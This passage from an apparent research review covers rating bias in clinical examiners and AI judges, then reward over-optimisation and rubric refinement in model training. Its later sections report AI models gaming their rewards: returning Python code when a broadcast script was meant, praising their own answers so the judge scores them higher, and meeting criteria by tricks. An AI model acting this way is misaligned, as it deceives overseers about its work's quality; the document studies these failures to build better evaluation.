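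The most recent experiment, *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters* (Humphrey-Murto, D’Aoust and colleagues, 2025), found no such effect. In it, 57 raters watched five videos of the same resident, whose performance was meant to be average in each. The mean rating was 6.00 after a positive handover, 5.90 with none and 6.28 after a negative one. The handover also didn't change how much supervision the raters thought the resident needed.

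The researchers had planned for an effect as large as the one in Ottawa. They would have needed close to 200 raters per group to detect a difference as small as the one they observed. They also suspect that a contrast effect interfered. The resident did unusually well in the first video, with an average of 6.92, and the next score fell to 5.05. The video the raters had just watched may have influenced them more than the handover they had read. Only 61% of those who received a handover found it credible. The study is therefore a reason to doubt that handovers always bias ratings by a large amount, but not to think that they are harmless.

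### What moves, the standard or the number?

Suppose an examiner has just watched good trainees and gives a borderline one a 2 instead of the 4 she would otherwise have given. She may think no less of him and be saving the higher scores for the good trainees. She may now expect more of an adequate trainee. Or she may never have known what to expect at this level, and be sensibly learning it from the trainees she watches.

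If the contrast effect changed only how a supervisor uses the scale, her written comments should stay the same. In the 2015 experiment, the tone of the feedback shifted along with the scores. So did the doctors' estimates of how many others would do better, which don't depend on the mini-CEX's labels. The interviews showed that trouble with the scale does affect ratings in other ways. According to *The influence of students’ prior clinical skills and context characteristics on mini-CEX*, students with low and high OSCE scores later received almost identical, inflated mini-CEX scores. But that problem obscures the differences between trainees that the contrast effect exaggerates.

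A change in the internal standard fits the evidence better. One theory holds that people judge how large or good something is by comparing it with the examples they have in mind, and recent examples come to mind easily. In *Comparatively salient*, Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates found signs that examiners' attention shifts too. They had 45 people, mostly health professionals and students, sort the comments from the 2015 experiment into piles by content. When examiners saw the borderline doctor first, most of their comments described a reasonably thorough history. When they saw the borderline doctor after the good one, who took a detailed history, only one examiner wrote such a comment, and more criticised disorganised questions.

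So an examiner may notice different things, not just judge the same things more harshly. The evidence is indirect, because the examiners were writing feedback for a trainee and may have left out much of what they noticed. Gingerich and colleagues also leave open whether the new comments were worse. Someone who has just watched a trainee take a thorough history may be better at spotting an incomplete one. The researchers suggest using the effect deliberately, by showing examiners good reference performances before an exam.

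The role of examiners' limited experience with first-year doctors is harder to assess. The examiners in the first experiment were experienced with the mini-CEX, and their years of practice were unrelated to their scores. But we can't infer from this whether more experienced examiners were less affected by the earlier videos. Years of practice are also a poor measure of how many first-year doctors someone has watched. Examiners' estimates of typical performance shifted easily, which suggests that even senior doctors remember only vaguely how first-year doctors perform.

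*Standardized examinees* found that inexperienced OSCE examiners gave borderline performances lower scores than experienced examiners did, and that their scores varied more. This shows that experience can affect marks, but the study compared examiners' overall strictness and didn't test the effect of the previous candidate.

Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate studied another kind of experience, contact with the individual trainee, in *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability*. In a simulated hospital day, three clinicians rated each of 60 new medical graduates on seven qualities. One acted as the graduate's supervisor, one observed throughout and one saw only the final report. On a five-point scale, those who saw only the report gave scores 0.38 lower for teamwork and 0.48 lower for communication with colleagues. The rater's role made no significant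 difference to scores for the other five qualities. The raters took turns in the three roles, so the gap probably reflects what they could see in each role rather than who they were. But a supervisor who knows one trainee well can still have little idea of what is normal for the trainee's year.

A direct test would record how many trainees at the relevant level each examiner had watched and check whether the contrast effect shrinks as that number grows. If it does, examiners who have seen few trainees are partly right to learn from the last few, and the remedy is a larger and more typical set of examples. If it doesn't, even an examiner who has seen hundreds will need something to compare trainees with during the assessment. An AI judge that scores each answer in a fresh conversation doesn't see previous candidates' answers, though examples in its instructions might have a similar effect.

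## Do the examples shown to an AI judge move its scores?

An AI judge has only the information a developer has given it, whereas a clinical examiner also remembers the last trainee. Many developers add material to the judge's instructions, hoping to make its scores more consistent.

Suppose the web shop's manager is about to rate the expert's bug report. An assistant could give her an intern's report to compare it with and ask which is better. He could show her a report that a panel marked 7 out of 10, so that she knows what a 7 looks like. Or he could tell her that a colleague gave the expert's report a 4, a verdict on the same work she is about to rate. AI judges receive all three kinds of information, and the effects differ.

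### A model to compare with

Asking a judge which of two answers is better avoids having to define what a score of 7 means, but comparing every pair of models takes a lot of judging, because 22 models form 231 pairs. Popular tests such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval therefore compare every model with one fixed model, the anchor, and rank the models by how often they beat it.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of anchor matters. The researchers had five AI judges compare every pair of answers from 22 models to each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0. From the 866,250 verdicts, they worked out the ranking that each model would have produced as the anchor, then compared it with the ranking from all pairs and with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers.

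They used Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. A τ of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

Using the best anchor instead of the worst raised τ with the human ranking by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. The judge GPT-OSS 20B gained the most, going from 0.200 to 0.505, which means the share of pairs it ordered as humans did rose from 60% to 75%. When all pairs were compared, using the best judge instead of the worst raised τ by 0.181. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge, and often more. "Often more" is doubtful, because the gap between best and worst tends to be larger among 22 anchors than among five judges. The standard deviation of τ was 0.057 across the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, and about 0.07 across the judges. Still,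 developers put much effort into choosing a judge and usually leave the anchor at its default.

The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. Weak models also made poor anchors, and models of middling strength made the best ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, τ with the all-pairs ranking was 0.818 for o3, 0.827 for the weak Llama 4 Maverick and 0.957 for the mid-strength Gemma 3 27B. The pattern was less regular against the human ranking, where o3 was still last but Qwen3 235B, a poor anchor against the all-pairs ranking, came second.

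### Why the champion is a poor yardstick

o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts can't be used to compare the other models with each other, because the results show only that they all lost to o3.

Let p be the chance that the anchor beats a given model on a prompt. A verdict counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has variance p(1 − p). Two equally good models get different verdicts on a prompt with probability 2p(1 − p), assuming the verdicts are independent.

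| Anchor's chance of winning | Variance of the verdict | Chance that two models get different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 9.5% |

Low variance makes a win rate more precise, but the differences between models shrink even faster. For example, an improvement might raise a model's win rate from 50% to 55% against an evenly matched anchor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins into ratings, the same improvement raises the win rate only from 5% to about 6% against an anchor that wins 95% of the time. The difference is about five times smaller, while the random error is only 2.3 times smaller, so the developer needs about five times as many prompts to detect the improvement.

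The real judges could also call a win slight or clear, which recovers some information. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of the comparisons distinguished between two models, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. To detect that one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a developer needs 617 such prompts. That requires a test of 1,372 prompts with o3 as the anchor, or about 1,010 with o3 Mini. Arena-Hard has only 750, so even a good anchor can't reliably separate models this close.

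"Middling" is relative to the models in the test, so the anchor has to change as they improve. Finding a good one takes little work, since a trial with ten prompts and as few as three models predicted fairly well how informative each anchor would be in the full test. For three models or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs, which needs no outside anchor.

No choice of anchor fixes a judge's circular preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When they do, the ranking depends on which model serves as the baseline.

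A badly chosen anchor mostly wastes comparisons. The concern with scored examples and earlier scores is that they change the judge's opinion of an answer, and these results don't show that a badly chosen anchor does that.

### An example with a score

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested showing scored examples to a judge on RewardBench 2, where each question comes with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response from 1 to 10 and got the question right only if the correct response alone had the highest score. Before scoring, it saw a response to another question and that response's score. The example was a correct response ("high"), an incorrect one ("low"), one of each, or a response from a different category of question. Lail and Markham also tried averaging eight scores per response.

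| Example shown | Accuracy, one score | Change | Accuracy, mean of eight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | – | 81.5% | – |
| High | 72.4% | +0.7 | 81.0% | −0.5 |
| Low | 73.8% | +2.1 | 81.7% | +0.2 |
| Both | 72.8% | +1.1 | 81.5% | 0.0 |
| Different category | 72.4% | +0.7 | 81.7% | +0.2 |

When the judge gives a single score, the gains from showing it an example are small compared with the margins of error of about two points, and they disappear when it averages eight scores. Lail and Markham attribute this to the example helping the judge use the scale more consistently, which averaging already does. An example from another category worked as well as a high-scoring one from the same category, which is consistent with this explanation. Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, helped more, raising accuracy by 3.0 points with one score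 and 2.1 with eight.

This was a weak test of trusted examples, because GPT-5.4 itself scored the example, so the score added no outside standard. The test also couldn't show whether the examples moved the scores, because the judge saw the same example for all four responses to a question. An example that lowered every score by a point would have left the accuracy unchanged.

Examples can move an AI judge's scores a good deal. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that when they used an AI judge to rate a financial adviser chatbot, adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In a related test, they gave five judges a reference answer to the question being judged, labelled as worth 5. This changed between 35% and 49% of the scores. Some of those changes were probably corrections, since a good reference answer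 helps a judge.

Examples scored by people give AI judges an outside standard, but the judges seem to learn mainly the range of scores from them. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had three open models rate answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Adding human-rated examples raised the spread of the models' scores from about 32% to 62% of the spread of human scores, but raised their correlation with the human scores only from 0.08 to 0.12. The models used more of the scale without agreeing much better with people about which answers deserved high marks.

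*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a similar result for models predicting how well exam questions separate strong students from weak ones. Four labelled examples raised GPT-5.5's overall correlation with the true values from 0.13 to 0.26, but among questions written for the same level of student, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The examples taught the model what values were typical of each level, but not which questions within a level separated students better.

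### An earlier score for the same work

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. AI judges often see such a number, because many systems have a model revise its work until a judge accepts it, and the record of earlier attempts stays in the judge's instructions.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge also read that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had supposedly received before, which was a random number below 4. The table shows how scores and pass rates changed from when the judges saw the text alone. Cohen's d is the shift in scores divided by their typical spread.

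| Judge | Shift in score | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

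Seven of the eight shifts were statistically distinguishable from zero; the exception was Llama 3.1 8B's. Being larger or more capable in general did not protect a judge from these shifts. Claude's scores shifted the most in points, but Llama 3.2 3B had a larger effect size (d) because its scores varied less.

All the earlier scores were failing scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would have raised the judges' ratings. It is also unclear how much the number itself mattered. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text an average rating of 5.00 when shown it alone, 4.80 when told it was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown an attempt number and an earlier score. Changing that score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference to how likely the model was to answer 4 or 5, so it may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before. On a summarising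 task, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27, as ordinary anchoring would predict.

Showing a judge an earlier score, even a sound one, causes trouble if the developer then treats the judge's score as an independent check. In a system that checks marketing messages against content rules, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 re-examine 222 messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On another 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

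Telling the judge to ignore such information does not reliably remove its effect. A warning removed the average loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. On the summarising task, the warning stopped the size of the earlier score from mattering, but GPT-4.1 still rated the summary 0.46 points lower with the record than without it. The drop was 0.43 when there was no warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 0.63.

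### Past cases and their outcomes

Seeing other work first can move a judge's scores in the opposite direction from seeing an earlier score for the work under review, as happened with doctors' scores in the contrast experiments. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found this in models that rated how well documents answered a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either excellent or irrelevant, followed by documents whose correct rating was 2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B rated the later documents lower after excellent ones than after irrelevant ones, an effect called threshold priming. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches and showed a slight reverse effect in the longest.

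A past case contains both the work and a verdict on it, and the two can move an AI judge's scores in opposite directions. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated their effects using requests for refunds, insurance payments and the like. In one request, a customer wants his money back for a computer game after an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. He bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for under two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion.

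The experimenters chose 65 such requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. With each request, they showed the model three past cases. These were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed so that the policy clearly favoured approval or denial. The experimenters varied the decision recorded in the cases independently of the facts. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model approved.

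| Recorded decision on the past cases | Their facts favour approval | Their facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Deny | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 points on average. When no decisions were shown, approval was 26.2 points lower with facts that favoured approval than with facts that favoured denial. For GPT-5.6 Luna, approval also rose in the first comparison, by 32.7 points, and fell in the second, by 21.0.

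The effect of the facts could be a bias, in which seeing good cases makes the model stricter, or it could be an inference. Next to three approved refunds for games played for under two hours, the customer's three hours stand out. If that inference only corrected the model's mistakes, it should mainly lower approval of requests that deserve denial. Yao and colleagues had people judge 40 of the requests. On the 39 where these people settled on approval or denial, the effect was about as large for requests they would approve (−24.6 points) as for those they would deny (−23.3). So the effect isn't merely a correction, although a model could still be drawing a sensible inference and giving it too much weight.

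The effects also depend on how closely the past cases resemble the request being judged. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions dropped from 42.7 points to 9.0, while the effect of the facts only went from −29.0 to −22.3. This reverses the overall direction for correctly decided cases. With near-copies of the request being judged, the model approved more often after correct approvals than after correct denials, by 15 points in the table (44.1 against 28.7). With cases that were only related, adding the two effects suggests that it would approve about 13 points less often after correct approvals. This estimate is rough, but it agrees in direction with threshold priming, where the earlier documents were also different items.

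These effects are on close calls. In a set of mostly clear-cut requests, the recorded decisions on related cases moved approval by only about 4 points.

### What should the judge see?

An AI judge's scores tend to move towards an example when it includes a verdict on the same or almost identical work. They tend to move away from an example of different work that is clearly better or worse, particularly when it has no verdict. Doctors' ratings of trainees likewise moved towards what the doctors had heard about a trainee and away from what they had watched others do.

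Examples tend to shift an AI judge's scores, but a developer can't use this tendency to correct scores after the fact. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing six other responses to the question. Mistral 7B tended to raise its ratings when all six responses were correct and lower them when all six were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the reverse. Averaging scores from judges that shift in opposite directions could hide the problem without solving it.

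The safest default is to show the judge the task, the criteria, any source material or checked reference answer it needs, and one piece of work, in a fresh conversation each time. Judging many items in one conversation is cheaper, but *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found that earlier verdicts shifted later ones, most of all on items the judge was unsure about. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. The judge should also not see scores from previous attempts.

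If a judge needs examples to use the scale properly, the examples should have human scores, include both good and poor work, and be the same every time. A fixed set may still shift the scores, but the judge then scores all work under the same conditions. When the judge compares models against an anchor model, the anchor should be close in ability to the models being tested.

Some trusted answers are more useful when the judge doesn't know they are trusted. Guerra and colleagues mixed in answers already known to be right or wrong. Without an answer key, four judges gave the right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and the wrong ones 2.32, which showed how poorly the scale separated them. When the judges could see the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

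A refund desk may have good reason to consult past cases, since customers expect consistent treatment. It could first have the model decide from the policy alone, then show it the past cases and ask again. If the decision changes, a person can check whether the past cases contained relevant information or only made the request look different.

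## What happens to a training reward when the model outgrows it?

A fixed set of criteria keeps an AI judge's scores comparable across answers, but the criteria stay the same while the model improves in training. The web shop's manager couldn't use her checklist of interns' mistakes to tell good work from outstanding work. If she trained a programmer with it and kept pushing him to score higher, he might start writing code to satisfy the checklist rather than to meet the shop's needs.

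### Full marks for everyone

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and a judge scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage, here measured against the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

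*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens when the reward is pass or fail. If each answer passes with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same score with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With groups of eight, a model that passes 10% of the time learns nothing from 43% of its groups. The formula is symmetric, so a model that passes 90% of the time also learns nothing from 43%. For a model that passes 99% of the time, the figure is 92%.

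A rubric with many criteria allows more distinct scores, which delays the problem but creates another when scores are near the maximum. Suppose all eight answers deserve full marks, but the judge wrongly fails one on a minor criterion. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about −2.6, the same as if it had scored zero and the others had scored full marks. So as real differences disappear from the scores, the judge's errors have more influence on what the model learns. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, so a small error has less effect.

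### Higher scores, worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training continues against an imperfect reward. They studied reward models, which are trained on examples to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its predictions, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

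The smaller reward model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation. For the simplest method, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

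Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training examples, it may keep scoring longer ones higher well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the reward doesn't easily explain the fall because, under fairly mild assumptions, the gold score would still rise with noise, only more slowly than expected.

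Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they didn't test it. Their gold score also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between that score and what people want.

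### Why errors at the top cost most

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask which errors in a reward do the most damage. They start from a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while penalising the model for moving away from its starting policy π₀. The best policy under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

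where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty and therefore harder training. The exponential favours high scores enormously. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer that scores 1 over one that scores 0.5 by about 150. Nearly all of the trained model's answers then come from the top of the reward's ranking, so mistakes further down hardly matter.

To make this exact, they rank the starting model's answers by true quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and assume that a faulty reward only puts them in the wrong order. Let g(u) be the true rank of the answer that the reward places at rank u. The trained model's average true rank is then

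∫₀¹ g(u)·e^(u/λ) du / [λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)]

The table applies this formula to a correct reward and two faulty ones. One faulty reward reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, and the other reverses the order of the better half.

| Training | Correct reward | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Light (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
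| Moderate (λ = 0.25) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Hard (λ = 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Very hard (λ = 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Within each row, training moves the model equally far from its starting point. Ranking the worse half backwards soon stops mattering, but ranking the better half backwards produces a rise and then a fall, much like the one Gao and colleagues measured.

The theory is simpler than practice, because a real judge can also give different scores to equally good answers. The ranking covers only answers that the starting model sometimes writes, so "the top" means the highest-ranked of those answers.

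### Criteria from stronger models' answers

A model rarely writes excellent answers early in its training, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models. Training an ordinary reward model on these examples gave worse results on medical questions. A model trained with that reward beat a stronger rival 22.4% of the time, compared with 26.8% when the reward model had learned from the weaker model's own answers. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of the strong answers.

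A written criterion is less exposed to this problem because it states what the judge should look for. In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. A judge uses the rubric to score the strong models' answers, and GPT-4.1 then looks for what separates the top two and revises the rubric. The scoring and revision can be repeated with the revised rubric.

One prompt describes a girl with pain near her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20, though only one called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. After GPT-4.1 added criteria for this difference and a smaller one, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

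The next table shows how a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, did on medical questions after different kinds of training. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

| Training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.17 |
| Imitating a strong model's answers | 25.8% | 0.30 |
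| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 0.30 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.29 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.32 |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.33 |
| Four pairs, from a varied set of strong models | 34.4% | 0.35 |

In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubric peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

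GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that disagreement between writer and judge wouldn't affect the comparison. But this means the win rate partly measures how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of real improvement.

Even the refined rubrics were poor at telling strong answers apart. They picked the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in 49.2% of pairs, up from 40.3% for the initial rubric, with ties counted as errors. Using a varied set of models gave 47.9%, slightly less than using one, but led to better training. Accuracy on strong answers, at least as measured here, therefore can't fully explain why training improved.

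### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Criteria written before training can't anticipate every habit that a model develops during it. In one earlier experiment, models learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant, and the judge believed them. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while training is under way:

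1. The current model and a control model each write several answers to the prompt. The control is either the model as it was before training or the version from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and turns the differences into new criteria with weights.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the original human-written rubric.
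4. A judge scores the answers against the enlarged rubric, and training updates the model.

This beat training on the human-written rubrics alone when the previous version was the control. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Correcting for answer length reduced the AlpacaEval gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it may reflect longer answers.

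Rezaei and colleagues justify the method by proving that if the rubric leaves out criteria that matter, the resulting error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a correct criterion lowers this bound, but the proof does not limit the error from adding a wrong one.

The control model is an earlier version of the model in training, so it is not a trusted standard. Comparing the two shows what has changed, and o3-mini has to judge whether the change is an improvement. The trusted part is the rubric that people wrote at the start. Before any online additions, training on human-written rubrics beat training on o3-mini's rubrics on seven of nine measures. On science and maths problems with expert-written rubrics, the win rate was 51.8% with the human rubrics and 46.4% with o3-mini's.

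A later method, *MetaRubric* (2026), also revises criteria in response to the model's errors, but is designed to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require.

### Closing loopholes with an anchor

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a better answer to compare with, written by a stronger model for the same prompt. This anchor answer is different from the anchor models that developers use for ranking.

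1. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes an anchor for each prompt, with the prompt's criteria in view. Two other models check it, and the developers keep only anchors that both accept.
2. During training, the model writes a group of answers and a judge scores them. The highest-scoring answer goes forward, because training pushes the model hardest towards it.
3. The judge compares that answer with the anchor on each criterion the answer has met. It looks for criteria that the anchor meets in substance and the answer meets only by a trick.
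4. If it finds one, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Any answer that breaks a prohibition gets a reward of zero.
5. If it finds no trick, it looks for the most important difference in quality and sharpens or adds a criterion. The difference can favour either answer.

The new criteria apply when the prompt next comes up, about 94 training steps later.

One user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", and the model returned Python code. The trick was obvious when the judge compared the code with an anchor that was a real broadcast script, so the judge prohibited programming scripts. On another prompt, about the effects of music on plant growth, the judge found no trick, but the anchor described real experiments and the model's answer didn't. The judge then changed the rubric to require at least two named studies instead of detailed examples.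 A model could meet that criterion by inventing two studies, so making a criterion more specific can also create a new loophole.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Arena-Hard 2.0 consists of difficult open-ended requests, and InfoBench tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Imitating the anchors | 1.3 | 82.2 |
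| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Online Rubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 |
| Closing loopholes only, no anchor | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Closing loopholes only, with anchor | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 |

With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate against the anchors peaked around step 100 and then declined, whereas with CARE it was still rising at step 300, where it reached 47%. In each of three repeat runs, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. It also rose from 30% to 69% over the same steps against a different model, which had played no part in training, so the improvement wasn't specific to GPT-4.1's answers.

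Closing loopholes without an anchor gave worse results on InfoBench than leaving the rubric alone. An audit suggests this happened because the judge made more mistakes about tricks. Two strong models both agreed with 95.2% of its decisions about tricks when it had an anchor, but with only 65.3% when it didn't. Human checkers gave similar figures, 99.1% and 67.1%. A false accusation can lead to a prohibition that gives good answers a reward of zero. Li and colleagues removed the anchor only from the loophole-closing half of the method, so it is less clear how much the anchor helps sharpen criteria.

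Imitating the anchors directly worked less well than using them to improve the rubric. For the Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, imitation lowered the Arena-Hard score from 3.5 to 1.7, while CARE raised it to 10.8. The comparison isn't quite even, because the imitating model learned from one answer per prompt, whereas CARE also used thousands of comparisons by a much larger judge, and each of its steps took 41% longer than training on a fixed rubric. Li and colleagues also didn't test imitation followed by CARE. Still, Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking in their medical experiment. A later section considers when demonstrations limit a model's performance.

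### Scoring against physicians' criteria

*CARE* leaves open whether experts would agree that the trained models are better. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Rubricon* by scoring trained models against the physicians' criteria in HealthBench.

Their method refines the rubric before training. A model drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps in four ways. It adds criteria from the other four drafts that the chosen one lacks, and it checks that the rubric covers everything the prompt asks for. One model writes deliberately bad answers, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists their defects. A model also writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer lists what is still missing. This last check is meant to address the problem of outgrowing,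 since it shows what an answer can lack and still get full marks. These defects and omissions become new criteria. Finally, the method deletes criteria that evasive answers can meet or that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one.

Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with Rubricon on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others. An AI judge checked the answers against the physicians' criteria and gave them 0.739, compared with 0.708 after training on rubrics from the best rival method (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.021 to 0.043). Two other AI judges gave the same answers 0.675 and 0.571, but Rubricon kept its lead with all three, so the difference between methods means much more than the scores themselves.

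A higher score on physicians' criteria still doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with either a weak or a strong judge. Of the criteria that the weak judge marked as newly met, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score rose until training ended.

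But the panel preferred that second model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, and preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and far less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is similarly weighted, with 76% on what an answer includes. So the trained model's score on physicians' criteria rose even though strong judges preferred the original's answers overall when they weren't using the rubric.

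The panel may have been wrong. It consisted of AI models, which might undervalue a thorough medical answer, and no physician checked whether it was right. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) says of its own stronger judge that "it is not ground truth". Still, the result is a reason to have physicians read the answers of a model like the one Tkachenko and colleagues trained, as well as counting how many criteria the answers meet.

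### Would expert answers work as well?

In *Chasing the Tail* and *CARE*, the trusted answers came from AI models much stronger than the ones being trained. The experiments show that better examples produce better criteria, and that a judge detects tricks more reliably when it has a vetted answer for comparison. They don't show that an expert's answer would work at least as well as GPT-4.1's. Expert answers would matter most to a developer training the world's strongest model, because no stronger model exists to supply trusted answers.

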